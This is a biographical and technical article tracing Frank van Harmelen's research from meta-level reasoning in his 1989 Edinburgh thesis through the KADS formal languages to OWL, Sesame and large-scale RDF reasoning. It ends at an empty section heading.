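# Frank van Harmelen: from meta-level reasoning in Edinburgh to hybrid intelligence

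## Reasoning about reasoning: Edinburgh and the 1989 thesis

Frank van Harmelen (born 1960) is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers write knowledge in a formal language so that a machine can reason with it. He has worked in the field since the 1980s, first on programs that reason about their own reasoning, and later on formal languages for the web and on AI that works with people instead of replacing them.

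According to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Brief CV*, van Harmelen studied mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam, then moved to the Department of AI in Edinburgh, where he received his PhD in 1989 for research on meta-level reasoning. In the acknowledgements to his thesis, *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference* (1989), he thanks Peter Jackson for inviting him to Edinburgh, Han Reichgelt for guidance in the difficult early years, and Alan Bundy for supervision at the end. Bundy, a specialist in automated theorem proving, supervised him only in the final year, though short accounts of this period tend to name him as the supervisor. The work grew out of a project on expert systems, and theorem proving came in late. Van Harmelen argued for meta-level reasoning, but his most striking result was a measurement of its computational overhead, which was discouragingly high.

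### Rules about blood tests, and rules about rules

A knowledge-based system, or expert system, is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by drawing conclusions from explicit facts and rules. It needs domain knowledge, which covers the subject itself, such as diseases, symptoms and tests in medicine. It also needs control knowledge, which covers how to use the domain knowledge, such as which rule to try first or when to abandon a line of reasoning.

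Van Harmelen illustrates the boundary between domain knowledge and control knowledge with two rules about blood tests. "Do cheap blood tests before expensive ones" looks like control knowledge because it specifies an order, but it is domain knowledge because it orders tests on a patient. "Try the rules that mention cheap blood tests before the rules that mention expensive ones" is control knowledge because it orders rules. Anyone can therefore classify a statement by looking at what it mentions. Control knowledge may still depend on the subject, as this example does, but "Try cheap rules before expensive rules" does not and could be used unchanged in a program for diagnosing engines.

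Reasoning about patients takes place at the object level, and reasoning about the rules takes place at the meta level. In most programs the meta level is hidden, because the programmer has built the order of trying rules into the interpreter, the software that carries out the rules. Van Harmelen wanted the meta level to be explicit, which for him required that a user could read the control knowledge and change what the program does by changing that knowledge.

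He took the arguments for this from earlier work. The first version of an expert system usually performs badly, and its builders can then repair the strategy without changing the medical facts. The system can also explain why it chose one rule over another. Finally, builders can use the same facts for both diagnosis and teaching, a point he credits to Joost Breuker and Bob Wielinga, whose KADS method for building such systems he later helped to formalise.

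### Where the reasoning happens

Many two-level systems existed by the late 1980s, each described in its own vocabulary. Van Harmelen reviewed fourteen and sorted them by a single criterion, the level at which the program is active at any given moment.

At one end of his scale, nearly all the computation happens at the object level. A fixed interpreter consults control statements at a few set points in its cycle. His example is Gallaire and Lasserre's version of Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. Users can change the order of rules and goals but nothing else about the search.

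In the middle group of systems, activity alternates between the object level and the meta level. TEIRESIAS, an early tool for expert systems, applied its meta-rules before every step. PDP-0, a model of how beginners solve thermodynamics problems, used its meta level only when it got stuck. In NEOMYCIN, a medical system, the meta level assigned subtasks and waited for the results.

At the far end, almost everything happens at the meta level, and object-level results appear as a by-product. In PRESS, an algebra program from Bundy's group, one rule is roughly to find the unknown's position and isolate it if it occurs exactly once in the equation. The rule is about how the equation is written, but carrying it out solves the equation. This reduces search because at any point there are far fewer sensible strategies than legal algebraic moves, and a wrong strategy tends to fail quickly.

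Van Harmelen preferred this kind of system because in the others the meta level cannot fully control the reasoning. In NEOMYCIN, for instance, once the meta level has passed a subtask to the object level, it cannot intervene until an answer comes back, even if the subtask turns out to be much harder than expected.

Within this group he favoured "bilingual" systems, in which the two levels use different languages and every object-level formula has a name in the meta-level language, much as quotation marks let us talk about a sentence. The languages can be two copies of the same logic, as long as the program can tell them apart. He gave four good reasons for this choice, all concerning clarity rather than speed. First, the two levels may deal with different subjects, such as medicine and search strategy, which may need different languages. Second, separate languages keep the two kinds of knowledge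 apart, so that each can change independently. Third, they make it easier to include control decisions in explanations. Fourth, the logicians Hill and Lloyd had started with one language and ended up with two when they tried to give programs about programs a sound theoretical basis.

He had built a system of this kind called Socrates, a toolkit for expert systems, with Reichgelt and Jackson in a project under Alvey, a British government research programme. Users could choose the logical language for the domain, the rules of inference for that language, and the strategy for applying them. The team worked with colleagues at GEC-Marconi to use it to find faults in a large real-time software system, allocate scarce resources, search for shortest paths, and rebuild an existing program that assessed the risk to patients arriving at hospital with chest pain. The chest-pain version had about 130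 rules and two strategies, one for easy cases and one for hard ones. The team also wrote a theorem prover as another meta-level strategy, and it uncovered several inconsistencies in those rules.

So the flexibility was real, but van Harmelen concedes that none of these applications ran fast enough for production use. By the time he submitted the thesis, no working version of Socrates was left, because the window software it ran on had changed and nobody had time to adapt the program.

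### What deliberation costs

To see when thinking about strategy pays, van Harmelen adapted a small model from Rosenschein and Singh. Suppose a program has two methods for solving a problem. Method x succeeds with probability px and costs cx to run; method y succeeds with probability py and costs cy. A program that tries x first always pays for x, and pays for y only if x fails. Its expected cost is

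cx + (1 − px)cy.

If method x succeeds with probability 0.8, method y succeeds with probability 0.3, and each takes 10 units of effort, then trying x first takes 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 units on average, and trying y first takes 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17. In general, the program should start with the method that has the higher ratio of success probability to effort.

The program does not know these numbers in advance, though. If it picks an order at random it pays 14.5 on average, so knowing the right order is worth 2.5. Finding the order takes work at the meta level, at a cost cm, and the work may give the wrong answer. If it gives the right one with probability pm, the expected net saving is

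(2pm − 1)|px·cy − py·cx| / 2 − cm.

The first term is 2.5 when the choice is always right (pm = 1), so any deliberation that takes more effort than that is a net loss even then. The term falls to 1.5 when the choice is right 80% of the time (pm = 0.8), and to zero when it is no better than a coin toss (pm = 0.5).

More effort presumably improves the program's choices, but with diminishing returns. One of his illustrative curves is pm = 1 − ½e^(−cm). With the numbers above, the best effort is about 0.92, which gives a correct choice 80 per cent of the time and a net saving of about 0.58. Beyond an effort of roughly 2.2, the program would do better to choose at random. He stresses that the curve is arbitrary, but with other curves of this kind the net saving also rises to a maximum and then declines into loss.

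The model leaves out many factors, some of which weaken the case for meta-level reasoning. For example, real programs do not start from a random order. If the programmer's built-in order is already right four times in five, the expected work without deliberation drops to 13, and even a perfect choice can save only 1. On the other hand, van Harmelen warns against judging meta-level reasoning by toy problems, where a little thought is enough and any serious effort is excessive.

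How large is cm in practice? He compared three ways of running the same Prolog program:

- direct execution by the Prolog system;
- execution by an interpreter itself written in Prolog, with one language for both levels;
- execution by a bilingual interpreter, also written in Prolog, which represents the variables of the program under study by special terms and has to do all the matching and substitution itself.

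All three followed the same search strategy, so the differences reflect only the slowdown from making the strategy explicit. The task was a standard benchmark, reversing a list of 30 elements by a deliberately naive method. The figures are logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one successful application of a rule.

| Prolog system | Direct | One-language interpreter | Bilingual interpreter |
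|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 7,500 | 311 | 0.7 |
| Quintus | 20,000 | 850 | 2 |
| BIMProlog | 17,000 | 326 | 1.6 |

The one-language interpreter ran 24 to 52 times slower than direct execution, and the bilingual one about 10,000 times slower. By van Harmelen's own counting formula the reversal takes 496 inferences. Direct execution therefore finishes in well under a tenth of a second, and the bilingual interpreter needs between four and twelve minutes. (At one point in the thesis he places the factor of 10,000 between the two interpreters. His table shows that it separates the bilingual interpreter from direct execution; the gap between the interpreters is 204 to 445.)

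Worse, the bilingual interpreter slowed down as the list got longer, because it keeps its own record of what every variable stands for, and that record grows with the computation. Direct execution and the one-language interpreter ran at a steady rate regardless of the list's length.

He cautioned that this was the most extreme bilingual design possible. It spelled out every operation at the meta level, even routine ones unrelated to strategy, such as matching two formulas. If those routines were built in and each counted as a single inference, the overhead on a simpler task, joining two lists, would fall to a constant factor of about twelve. He thought that estimate too optimistic, since the computation the routines require also grows with the size of the proof. The explicit interpreters in the experiment also had no chance to offset their overhead by following a better strategy than Prolog's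 own.

He discusses two studies from 1988 that did give them that chance, using one-language interpreters. Owen, working with a set of rules about protein structure, wrote a specialised interpreter that cut the number of object-level inferences by a factor of more than 300. It ran only twice as fast as plain Prolog, because the interpreter's own overhead used up nearly all of the gain. Lowe tried the same family of interpreters on electronic circuits and found a single combination that beat direct execution. In that case, reordering the goals turned exponential growth in the work into linear growth, a saving that eventually outweighs even a very large meta-level overhead.

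### Three remedies

The main known remedy was partial evaluation, which means running as much of a program as possible before its input arrives. The partial evaluator is given the meta-level interpreter and the object-level rules, but not the question the system will have to answer. It works through the interpretation in advance and returns a specialised program with much less overhead. In a small example of van Harmelen's, two conclusions that had taken 18 and 41 inferences took one each after partial evaluation.

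Partial evaluation requires too much to be known beforehand. An expert system learns new facts during a consultation, and a program specialised for the old facts is then out of date. When a choice depends on data that have yet to arrive, the partial evaluator must either stop or write out code for every branch, and the code can grow exponentially. It must also stop unfolding rules that call themselves at the right point, but no criterion for stopping can always be right, since it would solve the halting problem. Only strategies that do not depend on the problem at hand benefit fully, and those are the weak general ones that matter least in expert systems. Builders can supply hints for a particular application, and van Harmelen worked out several, but the technique then loses the generality that made it attractive.

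Partial evaluation did yield a side result. In a 1988 paper, which the thesis reprints as an appendix, van Harmelen and Bundy showed that it is essentially the same algorithm as explanation-based generalisation, a machine-learning technique. This technique derives a general rule from one example by proving why the example fits a concept and then dropping the incidental details. For instance, the learning program can take a box that can safely stand on a table and derive the rule that anything lighter than the table can safely stand on it. Partial evaluation finds this rule without an example, along with the other ways of satisfying the definition. The example narrows the search, but the resulting rule may be too narrow.

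His second remedy, partial reflection, fixes the interpreter's main loop in fast code and lets the user reprogram only certain decisions: which branch to explore, which goal to take up, which results to discard, and when to stop. In simulation, this needed about a tenth of the inferences of the full bilingual interpreter, and the overhead grew much more slowly. He did not build an efficient version. The third idea was to sort meta-level statements by type, so that the interpreter would consult only those relevant to the current goal. When the team tried this in Socrates, the system ran slower than before, partly because checking the types took as much time as it saved.

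Van Harmelen concluded that bilingual systems were the best way to make control knowledge explicit, but that their overhead remained a largely open problem and the main obstacle to using them in practice.

### Proof planning

In his work with Bundy, van Harmelen applied meta-level reasoning to mathematical proof, where it was more likely to be worthwhile. A program searching for a proof can usually apply many rules at each step, and the number of expressions it has to consider grows so fast with the length of the proof that exhaustive search is impractical for all but trivial theorems. In the cost model, deliberation can save so much search here that it is worthwhile even when it takes a lot of computation itself.

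Proof planning starts from the observation that many proofs share a similar structure. A tactic is a small program that carries out a stretch of proof, and a method specifies when a tactic applies and what effect it has. A planner called CLAM chains methods together so that the effects of one satisfy the conditions of the next. A proof editor called Oyster then runs the corresponding tactics and checks every step in the underlying logic. CLAM therefore does not have to simulate each inference, as the bilingual interpreter did. It can also use incomplete conditions, which take less computation to test, although some of the resulting plans will fail when Oyster runs them.

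A short example is the associativity of addition, x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z. The proof uses induction on x. It shows that the equation holds for 0, and that if it holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. Two rules define addition, 0 + y = y and (x + 1) + y = (x + y) + 1.

For x = 0, both sides reduce to y + z. For the induction step, the program may assume the equation for x and has to prove

(x + 1) + (y + z) = ((x + 1) + y) + z.

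This differs from the assumption only in the two occurrences of "+ 1". The planner marks them and looks for rules that move them outwards. The second rule of addition turns the left side into (x + (y + z)) + 1. Applying it twice turns the right side into ((x + y) + 1) + z and then ((x + y) + z) + 1. Each side now matches the corresponding side of the assumption inside the outermost "+ 1", so the two are equal and the proof is complete.

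Bundy's group called this movement rippling. It needs little search, because the program considers only rules that shift the marked differences in a useful direction. The same pattern fits many inductive proofs. Reasoning about anything that repeats, including loops in computer programs, requires induction.

Van Harmelen, Bundy and their colleagues Jane Hesketh and Alan Smaill reported the tests in *Experiments with Proof Plans for Induction* (1991). Bundy summarised these and later trials in *Proof Planning* (1996), where he describes a planning space that is typically many orders of magnitude smaller than the space of object-level proofs and needs little backtracking. CLAM found plans for a high percentage of the theorems in a large collection drawn from the literature, and the proof editors turned those plans into proofs. However, proof planning is incomplete, because a theorem may have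 a proof that no combination of the available methods can reach.

The planner was originally meant to complete a plan before the proof began. Bundy later explained in *A Critique of Proof Planning* that this was impossible, because the planner often cannot check whether a method applies until it knows the exact formula that the earlier tactics will produce. In practice it had to run the tactics as it planned. Christian Horn then dropped planning altogether in a system called Oyster2, which applied each tactic as soon as its conditions held, and got results comparable to those of the early versions of CLAM. Those versions therefore seem to have owed their results to the conditions attached to the tactics, not to planning ahead.

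Later versions recovered some of the advantage by leaving blanks in a proof for a missing lemma or a more general form of the theorem, and filling them in as the rest of the proof was developed. Incompleteness was harder to fix, because difficult theorems often need a new pattern of reasoning and a planner has only the patterns its builders gave it. Bundy also admits the temptation to tune methods to the few examples that inspired them, which leads reviewers to suspect that impressive results come from hand-fitting. His answer was to test on large, varied sets of theorems from independent sources and record how often each method was used.

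## Formal models of expertise: KADS in Amsterdam, 1990 to 1995

After his doctorate, van Harmelen returned to Amsterdam. He held a fixed-term research post under Bob Wielinga at the University of Amsterdam from 1990 to 1995, according to Academia Europaea's *Frank van Harmelen*. His thesis had already cited a 1986 work by Joost Breuker and Wielinga on keeping domain and control knowledge apart. Breuker, Wielinga and their colleagues made that separation the core of KADS, a method they developed with British, French and German companies in a European research project. KADS described expertise in diagrams and ordinary prose, and van Harmelen worked on giving those descriptions an exact meaning in logic. He also worked on reflection, a system's ability to inspect and change its own reasoning.

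### Describing the expertise first

In the early 1980s engineers usually programmed each piece of knowledge as soon as they got it from the expert, then corrected the running program. Fensel and van Harmelen (1994), in *A comparison of languages which operationalize and formalize KADS models of expertise*, list the faults of this approach, known as rapid prototyping. One person had to analyse, design, program and test at the same time, and different kinds of knowledge ended up mixed together. The programming language shaped how the engineer saw the expertise, and the finished program was the only record of it.

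A garage might use the rule "if the car will not start and the headlights are dim, conclude that the battery is flat." This rule combines a fact about batteries with a decision about how to use that fact. Someone who wants to use the fact for another purpose, such as predicting what a flat battery will do to a car, first has to separate it from that decision.

In a 1985 paper, the American researcher William Clancey showed that several expert systems with quite different code solved problems by the same method. Van Harmelen and Fensel (1995), in *Formal Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, date the field's shift from programming to modelling to that paper. If different programs share a method, an engineer can describe it without mentioning the programs. KADS therefore puts a "model of expertise" between the expert and the program. An ordinary software specification states which output each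 input should produce. A model of expertise also covers how the expert gets from input to output, since much of the expertise lies there, but it leaves out how the computer stores and processes the data.

### Four layers and a car that will not start

A KADS model of expertise has up to four layers. Suppose a car will not start and its headlights are dim.

The domain layer holds the facts about cars. A flat battery stops a car from starting and dims its headlights. An empty tank also stops it from starting, and puts the fuel gauge at zero. These facts don't refer to diagnosis, so a program for teaching apprentices could use them too.

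The inference layer names the steps of reasoning and the knowledge each step needs. The example needs two steps, "propose" and "confirm". "Propose" takes a symptom and finds something that causes it, which becomes a hypothesis. "Confirm" takes a hypothesis and looks for another of its effects among the observations. KADS calls "symptom" and "hypothesis" knowledge roles. A flat battery plays the role of a hypothesis in this model, but it could be the starting point in a model that predicts breakdowns. Because the steps refer only to roles, an engineer could attach them to a domain layer about diseases.

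The task layer puts the steps in order: propose a cause, try to confirm it, and if that fails, propose another. The strategy layer, at the top, selects between tasks that serve the same goal, such as this search and a look through the garage's records of earlier repairs.

In the vocabulary of the thesis, the domain layer contains the domain knowledge and the other three layers divide up the control knowledge. The thesis had treated control mainly as a matter of order, such as which rule to try first. KADS separates the order of steps from the kinds of steps the expert takes.

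### The layers in logic

*(ML)2* (van Harmelen and Balder, 1992) defined a formal language to make the layers precise, with a different logic for each kind of knowledge. John Balder worked at the Netherlands Energy Research Foundation, which collaborated with Wielinga's department on the language.

The domain layer of an (ML)² model is a theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, properties and relations. In simplified form, the facts about the car are:

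```
flat_battery → no_start
flat_battery → dim_lights
empty_tank   → no_start
empty_tank   → gauge_at_zero
```

This is the object-level theory. Its rules run from causes to effects, so a program that only draws deductions from it can conclude from a flat battery that the car will not start, but cannot deduce anything about the battery from the car not starting. To diagnose the car, the program must use the rules backwards, from the effect to its possible causes.

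For that reason the inference layer is a meta-level theory, whose subject is the formulas of the domain layer. An operation called lifting gives those formulas names that the meta level can use. It can rewrite the first formula, for instance, as the term `causes(flat_battery, no_start)`. The two steps then become definitions, in which S, H and F stand for any symptom, hypothesis and finding:

```
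propose(S, H)  if  symptom(S) and causes(H, S)
confirm(S, H)  if  causes(H, F) and observed(F) and F ≠ S
```

For the symptom `no_start`, the first definition allows two hypotheses, the flat battery and the empty tank. The second allows only the flat battery, because the observations include dim lights but not a gauge at zero. Neither definition specifies which hypothesis to try first.

Order belongs to the task layer, which van Harmelen and Balder expressed in dynamic logic, a logic for stating what programs do. Its basic instruction runs one inference step and records the result:

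```
propose(S, H)? ; history := history + (S, H)
```

The question mark allows any H that satisfies the definition. The history keeps every answer so far, so the task layer can check whether any remain. The whole diagnosis is a loop:

```
repeat
    find a new H such that propose(no_start, H), and record it
until confirm(no_start, H) holds or no new H remains
```

If the program happens to pick the empty tank first, confirmation fails. The history prevents the program from trying the tank again, so it finds the battery in the next round.

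The design is recognisably the bilingual one van Harmelen had defended in Edinburgh. Special predicates connect the two levels, letting the inference layer read the domain layer's axioms and their consequences, or add new axioms. His former colleague Han Reichgelt, by then in Nottingham, worked on a rival language called QIL, which also turned domain formulas into terms. Van Harmelen had found in his thesis that this kind of design was extremely slow to run, but an (ML)² model was primarily a specification for people to study before anyone wrote the program, so speed mattered much less.

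### Systems with a model of themselves

KADS had specified its strategy layer only vaguely, and most of the formal languages left it out. REFLECT, a European project in which van Harmelen took part, proposed using a second complete KADS model as the strategy layer, with the first model as its subject. The second model's domain layer contains the three lower layers of the first, rather than objects such as batteries and fuel tanks.

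Reinders, Vinkhuyzen and colleagues (1991), a group of thirteen that included van Harmelen and Wielinga, called this knowledge-level reflection. The program reasons about an abstract description of its own knowledge and methods rather than about its code. If a customer at the garage reports a smell of burning, such a program might find that no formula in its domain layer mentions burning and warn that the case lies outside its competence. *Model K*, written by members of the project, argues that judging one's competence is basically a diagnosis task, so engineers can model it with the same methods as any other diagnosis.

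CORDIS, the European Union's register of research projects, briefly describes several prototypes the project built. They assessed their own competence, reasoned under time limits, or replaced an unsolvable problem with a similar but simpler one. Fensel and van Harmelen describe a program that assigned employees to offices. One reflective module let the user limit the running time in seconds and the number of solutions, and the program could also break a hard problem into a series of increasingly complex ones. In Amsterdam, Bredeweg added a reflective component to GARP, a program that predicts how physical systems behave, and described it in *Expertise in Qualitative Prediction of Behaviour* (1992).

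According to the CORDIS record, the existing systems needed little or no modification, and one experiment joined several diagnostic systems into a much more powerful one without changing any of them. The project also hoped, based on the design of its reflective modules, that other systems could reuse them. Its guidelines covered two difficulties that any such system faces: how to keep the description true to the running program, and when to switch between solving the problem and reasoning about the solver. The cost model in van Harmelen's thesis addresses the second question, but the project's summary contains no timings that would help to answer it. Fensel and van Harmelen, however, note that this kind of reflection does not enlarge the range of problems a program can solve, but makes the program easier to understand and its parts easier to reuse.

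### What precision bought, and what it cost

Informal KADS models were more ambiguous than their users realised, and engineers sometimes reused the name of a step without its original meaning. Van Harmelen and Fensel cite Manfred Aben, a colleague in Amsterdam, who checked nine papers that used the standard KADS step "abstract", which turns raw data into a more general description. Only one paper used the step as originally defined, and some of the others gave it a different number of inputs.

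Formalisation also exposed a mistake in the theory. The KADS literature had claimed that the domain layer plus simple deduction would in principle solve every problem the domain theory could solve. Fensel and van Harmelen point out that the claim fails when a diagnostic program uses causal rules backwards, as in the garage example.

The same article compares eight languages for KADS models and attributes most of their differences to whether the designers wanted models that run or models with an exact meaning. In MODEL-K, a German language, the engineer writes each inference step as program code. The model runs efficiently, but programming details end up in the description of the expertise. (ML)² leaves those details out, but its models are harder to execute because it uses first-order logic. That logic is only semi-decidable, so a theorem prover can find a proof if there is one but may search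 forever if there is none.

Van Harmelen's colleagues wrote an interpreter for part of (ML)², restricted to rules of the kind used in Prolog. It treated a statement as false whenever it could not prove it. In the full language, failing to prove A does not make "not A" true, so a successful test run did not quite test the original model. Van Harmelen and Aben then wrote an interpreter for the whole language, but it was not guaranteed to be fast or even to stop. KARL, from Karlsruhe, was a compromise that limited the logic enough for every model to run, though more slowly than hand-written code.

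Fensel and van Harmelen suggested using (ML)² to state the expertise, then KARL to make it executable, then MODEL-K to make it fast. Engineers would have had to learn three languages, and they conceded in the article that large (ML)² models were very hard to understand, even for experts in logic.

Van Harmelen also helped test how usable (ML)² was. *Evaluating a Formal Specification Language* (Ruiz, van Harmelen and colleagues, 1994) sets out usability criteria and scores the language on them after applying it in two case studies, with a further study of reuse. *Evaluating a formal KBS specification language* (van Harmelen, Aben and colleagues, 1996) adds that the first, small case was used to test and refine the criteria, and the second was the main evaluation. (ML)² scored well on most of the criteria. The team conjectured that the close correspondence between informal KADS models and their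 (ML)² versions avoids some of the usual problems of formal languages. This is plausible, but a co-designer of the language also helped design the test.

Engineers needed extensive software support, and reusing pieces of formal models was difficult because the informal pieces behind them could be interpreted in several ways. A formal definition can fix one interpretation for future use, but someone first has to decide which interpretation is right. Reuse had been a main reason for separating the layers, yet Fensel and van Harmelen found no report of one domain layer being used with several inference layers. Some inference structures had been used in more than one domain.

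In their 1995 article, van Harmelen and Fensel answered the usual complaints that formal methods are too complex and too expensive. They argued that the finished program is often ten times as long as the formal model and harder to read. On expense, they argued that programmers have to resolve ambiguities sooner or later, and that mistakes cost more the later they are found. Both arguments are stronger for large systems than for small ones, where an engineer may find it cheaper to build the program and correct it.

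(ML)² only partly fulfilled the promise of checking a model before programming. An engineer can in principle prove that a formal model yields all the required answers and no others, but the two concede that proof techniques did not yet scale to models of realistic size. That left test runs as the only practical check, and (ML)² was poorly suited to those. Writing a formal model was still useful, because stating everything exactly exposes gaps and contradictions.

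A second European project meanwhile developed KADS into CommonKADS. More than 40 people worked on the project, according to VUB AI-Lab's *KADS-II ESPRIT Project P5248*. *CommonKADS* (Schreiber, Wielinga and colleagues, 1994) presents the method as a set of engineering models covering the organisation and the application as well as the expertise, and illustrates it with a system for designing lifts. (ML)² became the formal notation of CommonKADS, alongside a more readable semi-formal one. Balder and Akkermans supplied an editor, described in *TheME*, that displayed (ML)² models as diagrams and checked their syntax.

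The informal method spread widely among European companies and universities, but industry did not adopt the formal languages. In 1995, van Harmelen and Fensel had to take almost all their examples of formal methods in use from ordinary software engineering, including railway signalling and communication systems in Airbus cabins. They thought trying the new languages on real applications was perhaps the most important task left.

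## Professor at the Vrije Universiteit: web ontologies, knowledge graphs and machine learning

In 1995 van Harmelen moved across Amsterdam to the Vrije Universiteit as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in 1999 and a full professor in 2001, according to Academia Europaea. He soon had another opportunity to apply formal languages, this time to the web, after his work on the KADS languages.

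*On-To-Knowledge* (Akkermans et al., 2002) put the web at about a billion documents and more than 300 million users. Search engines matched keywords, so they returned pages that used a word in the wrong sense and missed pages that used a synonym. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, proposed a Semantic Web, in which publishers would also supply data whose meaning programs could process. Van Harmelen worked on the languages and software this required.

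### RDF, OWL and derived facts

The basic language of the Semantic Web is RDF, the Resource Description Framework, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It breaks information into triples of subject, predicate and object. Broekstra, Kampman and van Harmelen (2002), in *Sesame*, give an example that looks like this in simplified form:

```
mark_twain   hasName      "Mark Twain"
mark_twain   hasWritten   book_1
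book_1       title        "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer"
```

The object of the second triple is the subject of the third, so the triples form a graph, with things as nodes and predicates as labelled arrows. People now usually call a large graph of this kind a knowledge graph. Real RDF uses web addresses as names. If two sites use the same address for a book, a program can merge what they publish about it.

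RDF attaches no meaning to a word like `hasWritten`. A companion standard, RDF Schema, lets publishers declare classes and arrange them in a hierarchy. If Mark Twain is a famous writer, and famous writers are a subclass of writers, a program can infer that he is a writer. A program that only looks up stored triples would leave him out of a list of writers.

RDF Schema offers little beyond such hierarchies. The Web Ontology Language, OWL, adds ways to define a class by a condition, to combine classes with "and", "or" and "not", and to declare that one relation is the inverse of another. The insurer Swiss Life used the same constructions in an ontology of its employees' skills, written in OWL's forerunner OIL. It defined IT projects as exactly those projects for which the IT department is responsible. Suppose someone then enters three facts about a payroll project:

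```
payroll   type              Project
payroll   responsibleDept   ITDept
anna      worksInProject    payroll
```

A reasoning program derives that payroll is an IT project, though nobody stated it. The ontology also declares `projectMember` to be the inverse of `worksInProject`, so the program adds Anna to the project's members, and a search for people on IT projects will find her. The first inference depends on the word "exactly", which means that any project meeting the condition is an IT project. RDF Schema can express that every IT project is a project, but it can't express this condition.

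### From OIL to OWL

OIL came out of On-To-Knowledge, a European project that began in 1999 to help employees find knowledge in company intranets. The Vrije Universiteit coordinated it, with Swiss Life, British Telecom, the University of Karlsruhe and three smaller companies as partners. VU Amsterdam's *prof. dr. Frank van Harmelen* describes him as a co-principal investigator. The university's contact person was Dieter Fensel, van Harmelen's co-author from the KADS years. The project's method for building ontologies started from CommonKADS.

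*OIL* (Fensel, van Harmelen and colleagues, 2001) combined three traditions. Its layout came from frames, which gather the properties of a class in one place, and its notation came from web standards. Its exact meaning came from description logics, which are restricted logics for defining classes and relations. With the description logic behind OIL, unlike the first-order logic of (ML)², a program can always determine whether one class includes another.

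The designers gave up some expressive power for this. An OIL ontology cannot contain defaults, such as "printers use A4 paper unless stated otherwise", because a new fact could then overturn an earlier conclusion. They also split the language into layers so that users could work with only the features they needed. Their example defines a herbivore as an animal that is not a carnivore. A program limited to RDF Schema can still infer that herbivores are animals. It ignores the rest of the definition, so it misses some conclusions but draws no false ones.

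Even with these limits, a reasoner may need exponential time in the worst case, but results in practice were better. Ian Horrocks of Manchester, one of OIL's designers, had built a reasoner called FaCT. It checked all 2,740 classes of a large medical terminology for consistency and worked out their complete hierarchy in about 60 seconds on a 450-MHz PC. According to Fensel and colleagues, reasoners without its optimisations would practically never finish on ontologies that FaCT handled easily.

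OIL then merged with work from DAML, an American defence research programme, to form DAML+OIL. In November 2001 the W3C set up a working group to turn DAML+OIL into a standard, and more than 40 of its member organisations took part. The result, OWL, became a W3C standard in February 2004.

The working group defined three versions of OWL, each with a different balance between expressive power and computing time. OWL Full lets an author treat a class as an individual, so that "golden eagle" can be both a class of birds and a member of the class of protected species. No program can answer every question in OWL Full. OWL DL forbids this mixing of levels, among other things, and a reasoner can always reach an answer in principle, though the worst-case time is exponential or worse. OWL Lite is more restricted still, but its worst-case time remains exponential.

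Van Harmelen was one of many designers. Horrocks and Peter Patel-Schneider of Bell Laboratories were the specialists in description logic, while van Harmelen's background was in specification languages for knowledge-based systems. The OIL article has five authors, and its acknowledgements list sixteen other people who contributed to the language. He and Deborah McGuinness of Stanford edited the overview that introduced OWL to its users. In 2003 he, Horrocks and Patel-Schneider published *From SHIQ and RDF to OWL*, an article on how the language was developed from a description logic (SHIQ) and a web standard (RDF). He also co-wrote *A Semantic Web Primer*, the field's first textbook.

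His biography in ICAART's *Keynote Lectures*, the programme of an AI conference, lists Google, the BBC and Amazon among OWL's users. A company can use OWL without using much of its logic, however, and one of On-To-Knowledge's own trials suggests that a simple ontology may be enough. Swiss Life's accountants had to search a document of more than 1,000 pages on international accounting standards, and their searches worked only if they knew its exact terminology. A program extracted 1,500 concepts from the text, with 47,000 weighted links between them, and suggested related terms when a search went badly. The resulting ontology took no manual work to build and had no definitions like those in the payroll example. Users reformulated 70 per cent of their queries, on average 1.5 times. Sure and colleagues conclude that the ontology greatly improved the results, although these figures measure how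 often people tried again, not how often they found the right passage.

### Sesame

A database of triples for the Semantic Web has to return derived facts as well as stored ones. It can work out every derivable fact in advance, which makes queries fast but takes up space and means more work whenever the data change. Or it can derive facts when a query needs them, which saves space but slows down each query.

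Sesame, the storage engine from On-To-Knowledge, had a separate layer between the query software and the underlying database, so developers could switch databases without rewriting the rest of the system. But this meant Sesame had to evaluate queries itself and could not use the optimisation built into commercial databases.

The company Aidministrator built Sesame. Its employees Jeen Broekstra and Arjohn Kampman signed the project's report, *Sesame* (Broekstra and Kampman, 2001), and van Harmelen joined them a year later as third author of the conference paper. His university page calls him "one of the architects", which fits this record. The developers released the code in March 2002, and *Sesame Open Source release* announced two more years of work with the NLnet Foundation. The software was downloaded more than 200,000 times, and in 2012 the International Semantic Web Conference gave the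 2002 paper its ten-year impact award. Development has continued since 2016 under the name RDF4J.

### Reasoning over billions of triples

A reasoner that can handle a few thousand classes on one computer is of little use for a graph the size of the web. The Large Knowledge Collider, a European project that ran from 2008 to 2011 with van Harmelen as scientific director, built a platform for spreading reasoning over many machines. The platform was meant for graphs with billions of edges, each edge being one triple.

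His doctoral student Jacopo Urbani obtained the best-known results. In 2009 Urbani, van Harmelen and two colleagues took 865 million triples from the web and computed everything that follows from them under RDF Schema. A cluster of 64 ordinary machines produced about 30 billion triples in less than two hours, or more than four million a second. VU Amsterdam describes this as a roughly hundredfold improvement over earlier work.

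The method exploits the simplicity of RDF Schema. To conclude that Mark Twain is a writer, a machine needs one fact about Twain and one statement about classes. There are few statements about classes, so every machine can keep a copy of all of them and process its share of the facts independently. OWL makes this harder. If "ancestor of" is transitive, a program has to combine two facts about individuals, and they may be on different machines. OWL's designers had accepted longer computing times on one machine in exchange for greater expressive power, but that expressive power also required communication between machines. In 2010 the team extended the method to a limited part of OWL and ran it on up to 100 billion triples. The largest data sets were artificial, and the real ones had at most about 1.5 billion triples.

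Web data are also contradictory. If one site lists the giant panda as a herbivore and another as a carnivore, these statements contradict each other under the ontology above, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Van Harmelen's group therefore worked on reasoning with inconsistent information, finding the faulty statements in an ontology, and producing approximate answers.

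In a smaller project, the group translated the complete Dutch national guideline on breast cancer into a temporal logic, which can express the order of events such as tests and treatments. Academia Europaea credits the group as the first to derive formal properties of a medical guideline by interactive theorem proving, in which a person guides a program through the proof. Such a proof can show, for instance, that no path through a guideline leads to a treatment before the test it depends on, but not that the treatment is medically right.

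### Learning and reasoning

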